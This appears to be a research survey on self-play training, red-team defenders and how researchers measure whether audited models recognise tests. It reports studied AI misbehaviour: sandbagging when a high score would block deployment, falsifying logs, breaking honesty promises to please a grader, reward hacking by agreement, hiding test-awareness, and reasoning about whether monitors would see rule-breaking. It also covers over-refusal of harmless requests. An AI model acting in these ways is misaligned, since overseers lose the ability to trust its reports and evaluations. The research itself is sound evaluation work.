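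### When bad tasks enter the loop

Pu and colleagues show that a solver can go badly wrong when it learns the wrong pattern. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model as both proposer and solver on Python puzzles in which the solver predicts what a program will print. In some runs, a filter like the one in *Absolute Zero* rejected programs that crashed or gave inconsistent outputs. In others, they trained on every task that the software could parse.

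The reward also varied: some solvers earned it for correct output, and others for giving consistent answers. For the second group, if $k$ of a solver's 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of those attempts earned $k/16$, whether or not the answer was right. The table shows the share of test questions the solver got right at the end of training, for Python and for an invented language of simple integer expressions.

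| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct answer | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Correct answer | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |
| Starting model | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Without the filter, every Python solver collapsed. The agreement reward gives full marks to any answer that all 16 attempts share, even a wrong one. Within about 200 training steps, the attempts of solvers trained with this reward nearly always agreed and were almost never right. These solvers had learned something that predicts reward but has nothing to do with who wrote the task.

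The solvers rewarded for correct answers failed for another reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because it depended on the order of items in a set, so there was no stable answer to learn. The invented language doesn't allow such programs, and these solvers stayed near their starting score when working in it.

With the filter on, the Python solvers also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, on tests that Pu and colleagues derived from public benchmarks. This is further evidence that the solver's skills carry over. It also suggests that what the filter lets through matters more than the reward, at least for small models on these two kinds of puzzle.

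With the agreement reward and 5% of the failed programs admitted from the start, accuracy on output prediction was 0.668, almost the same as with the strict filter. Accuracy was 0.651 with 20% admitted and 0.004 with 40%. At 40%, the average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse.

In another run, the researchers kept the strict filter for 150 steps before admitting 5% of the failures. Accuracy at step 450 was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict filter. They conclude that relaxing the filter doesn't help even after training has stabilised. It is unclear why admitting so few failures would do much more damage when it starts later, and part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. If runs can differ this much by chance, a crossed test with one solver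 per proposer would be unreliable.

Another drawback of the strict filter is that it admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks to the pool late in training, so the solver mostly practised on stored ones. *OCNR* attributes later declines in self-play to tasks that narrow towards familiar problems, and *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues that loops often stall because new tasks contain nothing new to learn. Heavy reuse of stored tasks also gives a solver more chances to memorise them, which is another reason to write new ones for the crossed test.

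A crossed test can't detect learned habits in collapsed runs. If both solvers get almost nothing right on either proposer's tasks, the interaction will be close to zero whatever habits they have learned. The same applies if both get almost everything right.

### Attackers and defenders

In red-team training, the attacker acts as the proposer and the defender as the solver. The defender could lower the attacker's success rate by learning to judge whether a request is harmful, or by learning to refuse anything that resembles the attacker's writing.

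A crossed test can distinguish them if it includes harmless requests. Take defenders trained against attackers A and B, and have each attacker model write harmless requests on similar subjects, in the same style as its attacks. These results are again invented:

| | Attacks from A stopped | Attacks from B stopped | Harmless requests from A refused | Harmless requests from B refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
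| Defender trained with A | 90% | 75% | 20% | 6% |
| Defender trained with B | 76% | 91% | 5% | 19% |

The interaction is 30 points for attacks and 28 for harmless requests, so most of what these defenders learned about their particular attackers seems to be a tendency to refuse prompts written in those attackers' style. If every refusal rate for harmless requests were about 5%, the same figures for attacks would suggest that each defender had learned to recognise the harmful features of its own attacker's prompts. Neither result would show that a defender believed it had an opponent.

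A researcher should also test both defenders against a third attacker that neither has trained against. The crossed test measures how specialised a defender is, and the third attacker tests how well it works in general. A defender that stops 75% of unfamiliar attacks may be more useful than one that shows no specialisation but stops only half of all attacks.

The main published comparison between fixed and changing attackers is *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which describes a system called Self-RedTeam. One defender trained against an attacker that never changed, and another trained alongside an attacker that kept learning. The paper reports a further 17.33% improvement in safety for the defender whose attacker kept learning. It also reports that attackers trained in self-play kept producing varied attacks, while the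 attacks from an attacker trained alone became less varied.

The paper concludes that defenders trained through self-play learn robust defences rather than overfitting to particular attack formats. The results fit that conclusion, since a defender gains less from relying on any one style of attack when the attacker keeps changing. However, the second defender also saw a wider range of attacks, which could improve its defences even if the first had learned none of its attacker's habits. Training a defender on equally varied attacks from a fixed collection would test whether the attacker has to adapt. Testing each defender against several attackers would check more directly for specialisation.

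*Chasing Moving Targets* also used the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark to check whether defenders still followed ordinary instructions. Scores for the Qwen models held steady or rose by up to 4.5%, while the Llama model's fell modestly. This suggests that the Qwen defenders hadn't started refusing everything. But ordinary instructions rarely look like attacks, so a defender could do well on them and still refuse harmless requests like the one in the invented example.

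## Measuring whether an audited model can tell the audit from real use

In audits, researchers have also tried to measure whether the target model can tell that it is in a test, which is closer to a belief than to a learned habit. They mainly count how often the target mentions a test unprompted, how often a judge model labels the transcript a test when asked, and how often a judge shown an audit and a real conversation picks the audit as the real one.

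These measures can give very different results for the same model. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri to run nearly 150 audits of GPT-5.5, which hardly ever mentioned a test. But when they showed another instance of GPT-5.5 an audit next to a real conversation, it picked the audit as more realistic only 1% of the time. Part of the gap may come from reasoning the researchers couldn't see. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 either noticed the tests and didn't mention them, or was able to notice them but didn't until asked.

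### Counting mentions of a test

Verbalised evaluation awareness is the share of audits in which the target's reasoning or answers mention a possible test. A judge model usually counts these audits.

Rollback makes this count ambiguous. Suppose an auditor plays a developer with a broken program and rolls the conversation back twice, which leaves three branches. In the first branch, the target writes that someone may be checking whether it cheats, but it writes nothing like that in the other two. The audit scores 1 if suspicion in any branch counts, 0 if only the last branch counts, and 1/3 if the branches are averaged. The last-branch score is the easiest to misread, because the auditor may have rolled back to remove the suspicion.

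Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, track all three scores in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

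Researchers usually treat such rates as a lower bound, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the same institute. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of interactions, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The first pair of figures alone would suggest that the newer model was less aware of tests. The second pair doesn't prove that it was more aware, because the question may have led the model to look for clues it had previously ignored.

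The lower bound isn't strict either, because a model can mention a test without believing it is in one. Souly and colleagues counted any mention of a test, however hypothetical, and found that models often went on to treat the scenario as real. Models also mention tests during real conversations. Donnelly and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B requests from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and in 9.5% of cases it wrote that someone meant to evaluate it. The rate on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, was 7.5%. Some WildChat users may have been testing the model, so some of those mentions may be correct, but a raw count of mentions still needs to be compared with a baseline from real use.

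Researchers can probe a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises an audit, even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model tested. But these probes, like those for machine authorship, may only reflect differences in wording.

To get a better label, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, and to leave that judgement out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared. Neither their ten probes nor two other kinds of method could do so reliably. The trained model mostly reacted to exam-style questions. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on the MMLU exam benchmark and 5.0% on HarmBench,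 a set of harmful requests, so the result may not extend to a target that grows suspicious of a staged conversation. Still, nobody has yet shown that these tools can detect, in a particular case, that a model has recognised an evaluation without saying so.

### Asking a judge about one transcript

To calculate P(eval), a judge model answers $K$ probe questions about a transcript, such as whether the interaction is part of a real workflow or a test of the model. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ points to a test and 0 when it doesn't, then

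$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

If the judge reads the audit about the broken program and four of its five answers point to a test, P(eval) is 0.8. This is the share of answers that point to a test, and it doesn't mean that the judge is 80% sure.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judge models on 746 transcripts they had collected, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They wrote or borrowed 20 probe questions and, for each judge, chose the set of up to five that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A set that works well for one model can work badly for another, and choosing a separate set for each judge raised the AUROC by as much as 0.08.

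The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These are good scores, but most of the evaluation transcripts were benchmark items such as exam questions, which a judge can recognise without noticing anything about an auditor.

Li and colleagues also ran about 50 Petri audits on each of three models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, and had each model judge its own audits. The last column of the table shows the average of their published scores for the separate questions.

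| Judge | Lowest score on any question | Highest | Average P(eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The overall average, 0.83, is the lowest of the 13 benchmarks compared, so these judges found Petri's audits slightly harder to recognise than ordinary benchmarks. GPT-5.4's answers depended heavily on the question. It labelled 38% of the audits as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, and 90% when asked how natural the interaction seemed. Two studies that each asked only one of these questions could have reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.4 usually recognises the audits.

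Judges can also read the same clue in opposite ways. One transcript contained a request for a spreadsheet of a company's profits and a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note as proof of a test. GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too and called the task practical.

The main weakness of P(eval) is that asking a model whether it is being tested can make it suspect a test. Li and colleagues use AUROC partly for this reason, since AUROC stays the same if the question raises every score equally. But if the question adds 0.3 to the scores of ambiguous real conversations and nothing to those of obvious tests, the order of the scores can change. They treat the result as an upper bound on awareness, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The upper bound also assumes that the judge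 answers honestly, which they did not test.

### Who wrote the assistant's replies

Li and colleagues ran a crossed experiment that superficially resembles the one missing from self-play research. They took publicly shared, real coding sessions in which the assistant was one of six models. The same six models then judged the sessions, with about 50 judgements for each of the 36 pairings of judge and assistant. Each score was the average of two probe questions.

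Their statistical model is much the same as the one for a crossed test of solvers and proposers:

$$P(\text{eval})_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ stands for the model that generated the session, $\beta_j$ for the judge, $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ for any special fit between the two, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ for whatever remains. The analysis divides the variance in the scores between them:

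| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which model judged | 27.08% |
| Which model generated the session | 11.25% |
| Particular pairings of the two | 3.21% |
| Everything else | 58.47% |

Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Ideally, the generating model would have made no difference, since every session was real. The average P(eval) was 0.410 for Claude sessions, 0.527 for GPT sessions and 0.603 for Gemini sessions.

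Judges didn't much favour replies from their own model family. The average was 0.498 when judge and generator came from the same family and 0.521 when they didn't. The published averages fit a design with two models from each family. If so, a strict judge or a natural-sounding generator would affect both averages equally. If judges had recognised their own family's replies and taken them as a sign of real use, the gap should have been larger.

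The generator's effect could come from its replies or from the kinds of request its users make. To separate these, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original reply, P(eval) was 0.569 for the Opus 4.5 sessions and 0.717 for the GPT-5.4 ones. When the judge wrote its own reply to the same message, the scores were 0.488 and 0.406. So the requests made to Opus looked slightly more like tests than those made to GPT-5.4, but the difference in the two models' reply styles more than offset this.

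Scores fell for all six groups of sessions when the judge wrote the reply, from an average of about 0.68 to 0.42. The replies probably differed in more than authorship, because the original ones came from coding agents with tools and the judges had no tools when they wrote theirs. The drop therefore may not mean that a model finds its own writing more natural. In full sessions, replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own text left the generator's share of the variance at 8% to 11%.

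People made the requests in these sessions, and the models under comparison wrote only the assistant's side. The 11.25% is therefore not evidence that a target recognises its auditor or that a solver recognises its proposer. It does give reason for caution about the method, because a judge that compares GPT's audits with Claude's real sessions may respond to the difference between the two assistants.

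The warning may matter less for some comparisons than for others. Kissane and colleagues ran the same audit scenario on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 and had both models judge the results. The judges differed greatly in how well they spotted audits, but the choice of target model made little difference. With only one scenario and ten audits per target, the study could have missed a modest effect.

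### Comparing an audit with a real conversation

For the realism win rate, the judge learns from Kissane and colleagues' prompt that one transcript comes from "a synthetic evaluation setting" and the other from a real user. Because the judge only has to decide which transcript is the test, without having to think of the possibility of a test on its own, Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound on awareness.

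The win rate counts the judge's mistakes, so a low rate means the audit is easy to detect. A rate of 10% means the judge identified the audit in 90% of pairs, and 50% means it did no better than guessing. Ahlqvist and colleagues used another instance of the target as the judge. In their experiments, Petri's standard audits had win rates of 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. In a separate run with a stronger auditor, the rate for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was 66%, so it mistook the audit for the real conversation in about two thirds of pairs.

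The order of the transcripts matters too. Suppose a judge compares the audit about the broken program with 20 real conversations, once in each order. The audit wins 3 of the 20 comparisons (15%) when it comes first and 9 (45%) when it comes second, so its overall win rate is 30%.

A gap of that size is realistic. In spring 2026 Achu Menon, working with Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire, compared ten Petri audits with ten technical conversations from WildChat. The audits' win rate was higher when the judge saw them second, by 30 to 43 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet's reasoning described one transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and "a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

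Menon recommends showing the transcripts in both orders and using the win rate alongside other measures. Both are sensible, but averaging over the two orders doesn't remove all of the distortion. Suppose the judge simply picks the second transcript in a share $b$ of pairs, and in the rest picks the audit with probability $w$. Then

$$\text{win rate when first} = (1-b)w, \qquad \text{win rate when second} = b + (1-b)w$$

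The win rates in the two orders differ by $b$ and average $b/2 + (1-b)w$. In the example, $b$ is 0.30 and $w$ is about 0.21, so a judge that never picked by position would have given the audit a win rate of 21% instead of the balanced 30%. On the same assumptions, position alone would add 3.5 to 4.5 points to Opus 4.5's balanced win rates, which were only 4.4% to 7%.

Position bias can affect the win rate less when an audit is obvious. Kissane and colleagues report an average win rate of 4.6% for Petri's default audits, also with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. If they showed the two orders equally often, the win rates for the two orders can't have differed by more than about 9 points. Position bias is therefore likely to grow as audits become more realistic, which is when researchers most want to rely on the measure.

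Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 for clearly synthetic to 10 for clearly real. No audit's average rating was higher than that of any real conversation, which implied a win rate of 0%. In pairs, even with the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 gave the audits win rates of 28% to 45%. The model therefore separated the two kinds of transcript better when it saw them one at a time. This undermines the idea of an upper bound, since a judge that does poorly on pairs may still recognise an audit when shown only that transcript. Menon slightly reworded the prompt and tested only two judges, both from Anthropic, so other judges may behave differently.

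The choice of real conversations also affects the result. If they are all routine coding sessions and the audits all involve misbehaviour, the judge can succeed by picking the transcript with misbehaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses 30 real sessions for comparison, including ten in which the assistant misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify the audit. Each audit continues a real session, and the paper compares the audit's win rate with that session's. The difference shows how much the auditor's additions reduce realism.

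Inconsistent preferences in the judge are a more awkward problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo, when judging answers to instructions, sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, even in cases where the order of presentation made no difference. That was an older model on another task, but a judge of realism with the same fault could rank two audits differently depending on which real conversations it compared them with.

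### What gives an audit away

Kissane and colleagues looked at the reasons that a judge gave when it correctly picked out an audit. They used a single scenario, in which the auditor tests whether a coding assistant will cheat on a debugging task. After skimming the judge's reasoning, they chose four recurring complaints and had another model count them:

- The transcript is too clean. Real projects tend to contain clutter that has nothing to do with the task.
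- The user behaves in ways that a real user wouldn't.
- The pressure on the assistant seems artificial.
- The tool results contradict one another. The auditor has to remember every file and output that it has made up.

When the auditor could draw on real code and system prompts, the judge flagged transcripts as too clean much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger project is harder to keep track of. These categories are best treated as possible explanations to test, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones and the researchers picked the four categories by hand.

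Souly and colleagues divide such cues into those that come from the task and those that come from the environment, which includes the user's manner and the tool results. A request to retrain a model so that it stops reporting wrongdoing is a task cue, because it is unusual whoever makes it and may lead a target to suspect a test. In the list above, inconsistent tool results clearly belong to the environment, while artificial pressure could belong to either, depending on whether the scenario calls for it.

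To isolate the effect of the environment, Souly and colleagues took real coding sessions from their own institute, had a model summarise the tasks, and had an auditor recreate them in an imitation of the coding product. Most of the models did worse than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best, the preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all of them rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than the real sessions. Their reasoning often referred to the high stakes and sensitive subject matter.

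The near-chance results may no longer hold. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the better of their two methods for making audits realistic, the audits' win rate stayed below 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The study differs too much from that of Souly and colleagues for a direct comparison, but these newer models could evidently find plenty of cues in the environment when the task was ordinary.

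How well an audit predicts a model's behaviour in real use depends on what makes the model suspicious. If a strange task makes it suspicious, the same task should do so in real use too, so its behaviour in the audit may still be a fair guide. A fake environment is a more serious problem because it gives the model a reason for suspicion that would be absent in real use. Souly and colleagues make this argument only for tasks that occur in both audits and real use. Many of the most dangerous tasks have no real sessions to compare with, because nobody yet gives models such work.

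### Real conversations mistaken for tests

A judge model that treats strangeness as a sign of a test will also misjudge real transcripts that are strange. Kissane and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts, with the usual instruction that one was a test. It judged harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions the most realistic. Conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations fell in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this pattern.

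When Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts one at a time, it sometimes rated real coding sessions as almost certainly tests. Its ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, so even the wrong ones tended to be extreme. The crossed experiment by Li and colleagues points to the same problem on a larger scale. Every session in it was real, but the average P(eval) was about 0.51.

Unprompted suspicion of real users seems to be much rarer in these models. Kissane and colleagues took the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations and had Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 write new replies. Both mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time. The Qwen model that Donnelly and colleagues tested did so 9.5% of the time, but on a different selection of chats and with a different judge.

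If a judge labels 90% of a developer's audits as tests, the developer can learn little about their realism from that figure alone. The developer also needs the false-alarm rate, which is how often the judge labels real conversations on equally odd or harmful subjects as tests. If that rate is 85%, the subject matter accounts for most of the test labels, and a more lifelike auditor would hardly reduce them.

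### Recognising the auditor's writing

None of these measures tests whether the judge recognises who wrote the scenario. A judge can identify an audit because the prose reads like a language model's, because a file's contents change between two tool calls, or because users rarely ask for help with sabotage. All three count equally towards the win rate, so it can't distinguish recognition of an author (levels 2 and 3) from recognition of a purpose (level 4).

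"Too clean" and "unrealistic user" are the giveaways listed by Kissane and colleagues that come closest to describing an author's habits. Even these don't necessarily show that a machine wrote the scenario, since a person writing in a hurry might also leave out incidental details and give the user stilted lines. Contradictory tool results are a sign of simulation, which a judge could notice without any sense of the writer's style.

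There is some evidence that the choice of auditor affects how realistic an audit is. When Kissane and colleagues had auditors stage routine, benign coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic transcripts than Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks were the same, so the difference must come from how the two models staged them. But it could simply reflect skill, since a more capable auditor should be better at keeping the details consistent.

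In the main experiments, Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. As the judge, it read text from its own model on both sides of the conversation, and it still identified the default audits more than 95% of the time. If a model's own writing seems natural to it, that effect was far too weak to make these audits pass as real. Familiarity with its own writing may also have helped it catch them. We can't tell from this experiment, because nobody compared Sonnet with an equally capable judge from another model family on the same audits.

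A crossed design that varied the auditors instead of the assistants could test whether models are better at recognising audits they wrote themselves. Several models would each act out the same scenarios with the same target, and every model would then judge all the transcripts. The judges could see only the auditor's text, so that the target's replies didn't influence the verdict. If each judge was unusually good at spotting its own model's audits, after adjusting for how accurate each judge is overall and how hard each auditor's audits are to spot, that would be evidence that authorship affects recognition. No published study seems to have done this.

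These measures are even less informative for a self-play solver. A puzzle in the style of *Absolute Zero* has no user to behave oddly and no tool results to contradict one another. P(eval) would probably be high even for puzzles written by people. MMLU consists of exam questions written for people, and Donnelly and colleagues found that the original Qwen3.5-27B remarked that the item looked like a test question in 34.5% of cases.

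## Separating machine authorship, a test and an opponent

Recognising that a machine wrote a task does not by itself show that the task is a test or that someone is trying to trick the model. Machine authorship is weaker evidence for either conclusion if machines also write many ordinary tasks.

### What authorship reveals about purpose

Suppose that 10% of a model's interactions are tests and that machines write 90% of those tests. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a machine-written task is a test:

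$$P(T \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(M \mid T)\,P(T) + P(M \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

Here $T$ is a test, $R$ is a real request and $M$ means that a machine wrote the text. If machines write only 5% of real requests, the chance that a machine-written text is a test is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. If they write half of real requests, it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or 17%. So machine authorship becomes weaker evidence of a test as agents write more of the real requests that other agents receive, even if the tests stay the same.

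These figures assume that the model always distinguishes machine-written text from human text. Suppose instead that it flags 80% of machine-written text and 20% of human text. Several models did worse than this when researchers asked them directly.

| Share of real requests that machines write | Chance of a test, with perfect recognition | Chance of a test, after an unreliable flag |
|---|---|---|
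| 5% | 67% | 26% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 17% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, machine authorship is as common in real use as in tests, so recognising it does not change the probability that a task is a test.

Other clues can matter more. In the form of odds, the rule is a simple multiplication:

$$\frac{P(T \mid M)}{P(R \mid M)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(M \mid T)}{P(M \mid R)}$$

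If half of real requests are machine-written, the odds that a machine-written task is a test are 1/9 × 1.8, or 0.2. If the task also invites the model to delete some evidence, and such invitations are ten times as common in tests as in real requests, the odds rise to 2 and the chance of a test is back to 67%. But this calculation assumes the two clues are independent. If machines write nearly all such invitations, both in tests and in real use, knowing that a machine wrote the task adds almost no evidence once the model has read the invitation, and the chance is closer to 53%.

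Machine authorship is even weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose 85% of interactions are real requests, 10% are tests and 5% are attacks, and machines write 50% of the real requests, 90% of the tests and 60% of the attacks. The probability that a machine-written task is an attack is then 0.03/0.545, or 5.5%, barely more than the 5% for all interactions.

In a closed self-play loop, a machine writes every task and every task is for training, so authorship can't help a solver tell one task's purpose from another's. If a solver inferred from a puzzle's style that it was being trained, it would be relying on associations learned before self-play began.

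Models don't necessarily weigh clues this carefully. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model, describes an audit about collusion between AI agents. Sonnet 4.5 took the opening message for an automated trigger from a research pipeline, then suspected a test or a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards). Its reasons included having to work autonomously and being able to edit configuration files, both of which Anthropic notes are fairly common in real use. The model was right that something was wrong with the scenario, but some of its reasons hardly distinguish tests from real work. It also didn't settle whether it faced a test or an attack.

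### Reasoning about oversight and reward

During training, some models have become more likely to reason about a task's purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed this change in OpenAI's o3. Bronson Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the scenario's narrative. In one example, o3 had instructions not to use code to help with a question. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that whoever monitored the conversation would see the code run, and decided to obey.

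That counts as metagaming whether the model thinks it is in training, a test or real use, even if it hasn't decided which or is wrong about what the environment rewards. The definition is therefore broader than evaluation awareness in the sense of a model believing it is being tested.

One stage of o3's training used reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Early in this stage, o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested in 2% of alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as intended). This later rose to 20.6%, although the stage included no alignment environments. On capabilities evaluations, which were hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broad sense rose on both kinds of evaluation.

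Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one environment metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did affect it. o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training when Schoen and Nitishinskaya told it that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

A note in OpenAI's copy of the post adds that o3 didn't get significantly better at telling real transcripts from evaluations when asked afterwards. So training seems to have changed how readily it thought about tests more than its ability to recognise them.

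Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects on metagaming. The table shows the share of samples that contained it late in capabilities training and in the released o3.

| Environment | What the model faces | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | A software task that can't be done, with pressure to claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% |
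| Sandbagging QA | A quiz where a high score has an unwelcome consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | Readings above a limit, with a goal that favours falsifying them | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions in Log Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model had stopped metagaming or had only stopped writing it down. In Sandbagging QA, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Two other environments involved a survey about power-seeking and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On the survey, reasoning about oversight increased during capabilities training, with no significant net change in misaligned actions.

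Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic. Different models produced the two samples, so the rates aren't comparable.

A serious objection to the definition is that a text doesn't always make clear what lies outside its narrative. If a user pastes in a broken function and writes "make this pass", a model that works out which tests the user will run may be doing exactly what the user wants, or it may be neglecting the real request in favour of the tests. Which of these it is doing depends on the user's intentions, which the model can only guess at. But guessing at them also means reasoning about something outside the narrative, so a model could hardly avoid metagaming by thinking harder about what it should ignore.

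The word "test" has a similar problem. A researcher can turn a real user's message into a test by replaying it unchanged to a model.

The concept is still defensible because many of the examples aren't ambiguous. A model that considers breaking an instruction and whether anyone would notice is reasoning about getting caught, whatever the scenario's author intended. The objection therefore weakens the exact percentages more than the trend, since an unclear definition can't by itself make the same model meet it more often as training goes on.

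### An author, a grader or a score

Metagaming doesn't have to involve an author. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples, o3 raised the possibility that the dataset's scoring used a language model to judge how believable its answer was. In another, it tried to maximise the "final reward of this conversation". o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario.

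o3 also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 used the word for almost anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment. A name in a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model has recognised a particular author.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the grader from other parties. Their method changes what a model believes about each one:

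1. Generate thousands of documents, such as articles and internal memos, that describe a world where the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show each behaviour.

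The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. The conflict between the two parties also matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader's preference, a model inclined to please users might act as if users shared it.

In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training, with about 300 samples per condition.

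| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

They measure the gap in log-odds, which avoids distortion near 0% and 100%:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates in each row. The gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplies them by nearly 70 later.

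A version with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, gave similar results. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did. When Højmark and colleagues set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The increase was therefore mostly specific to the grader rather than a greater tendency to believe the documents.

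One complication is that both sets of documents cut the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more salient. The strength of the coding trend also varied between evaluations. Even so, the method passed a useful check in which Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party for each version.

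A model's awareness of the grader does not always appear in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

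That is good evidence that some large models represent a grader and act on that representation. But in self-play the grader isn't the proposer, so a solver could reason at length about how its answer will be checked without considering who wrote the puzzle.

### Suppressing the belief that it is a test

Anthropic's system card also reports an experiment on whether suspecting a test changes how a model behaves. The researchers split Sonnet 4.5's internal activity into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that finds separate patterns in the activations. They then looked for features that became more active on alignment tests between an early stage of the model's later training and the final model.

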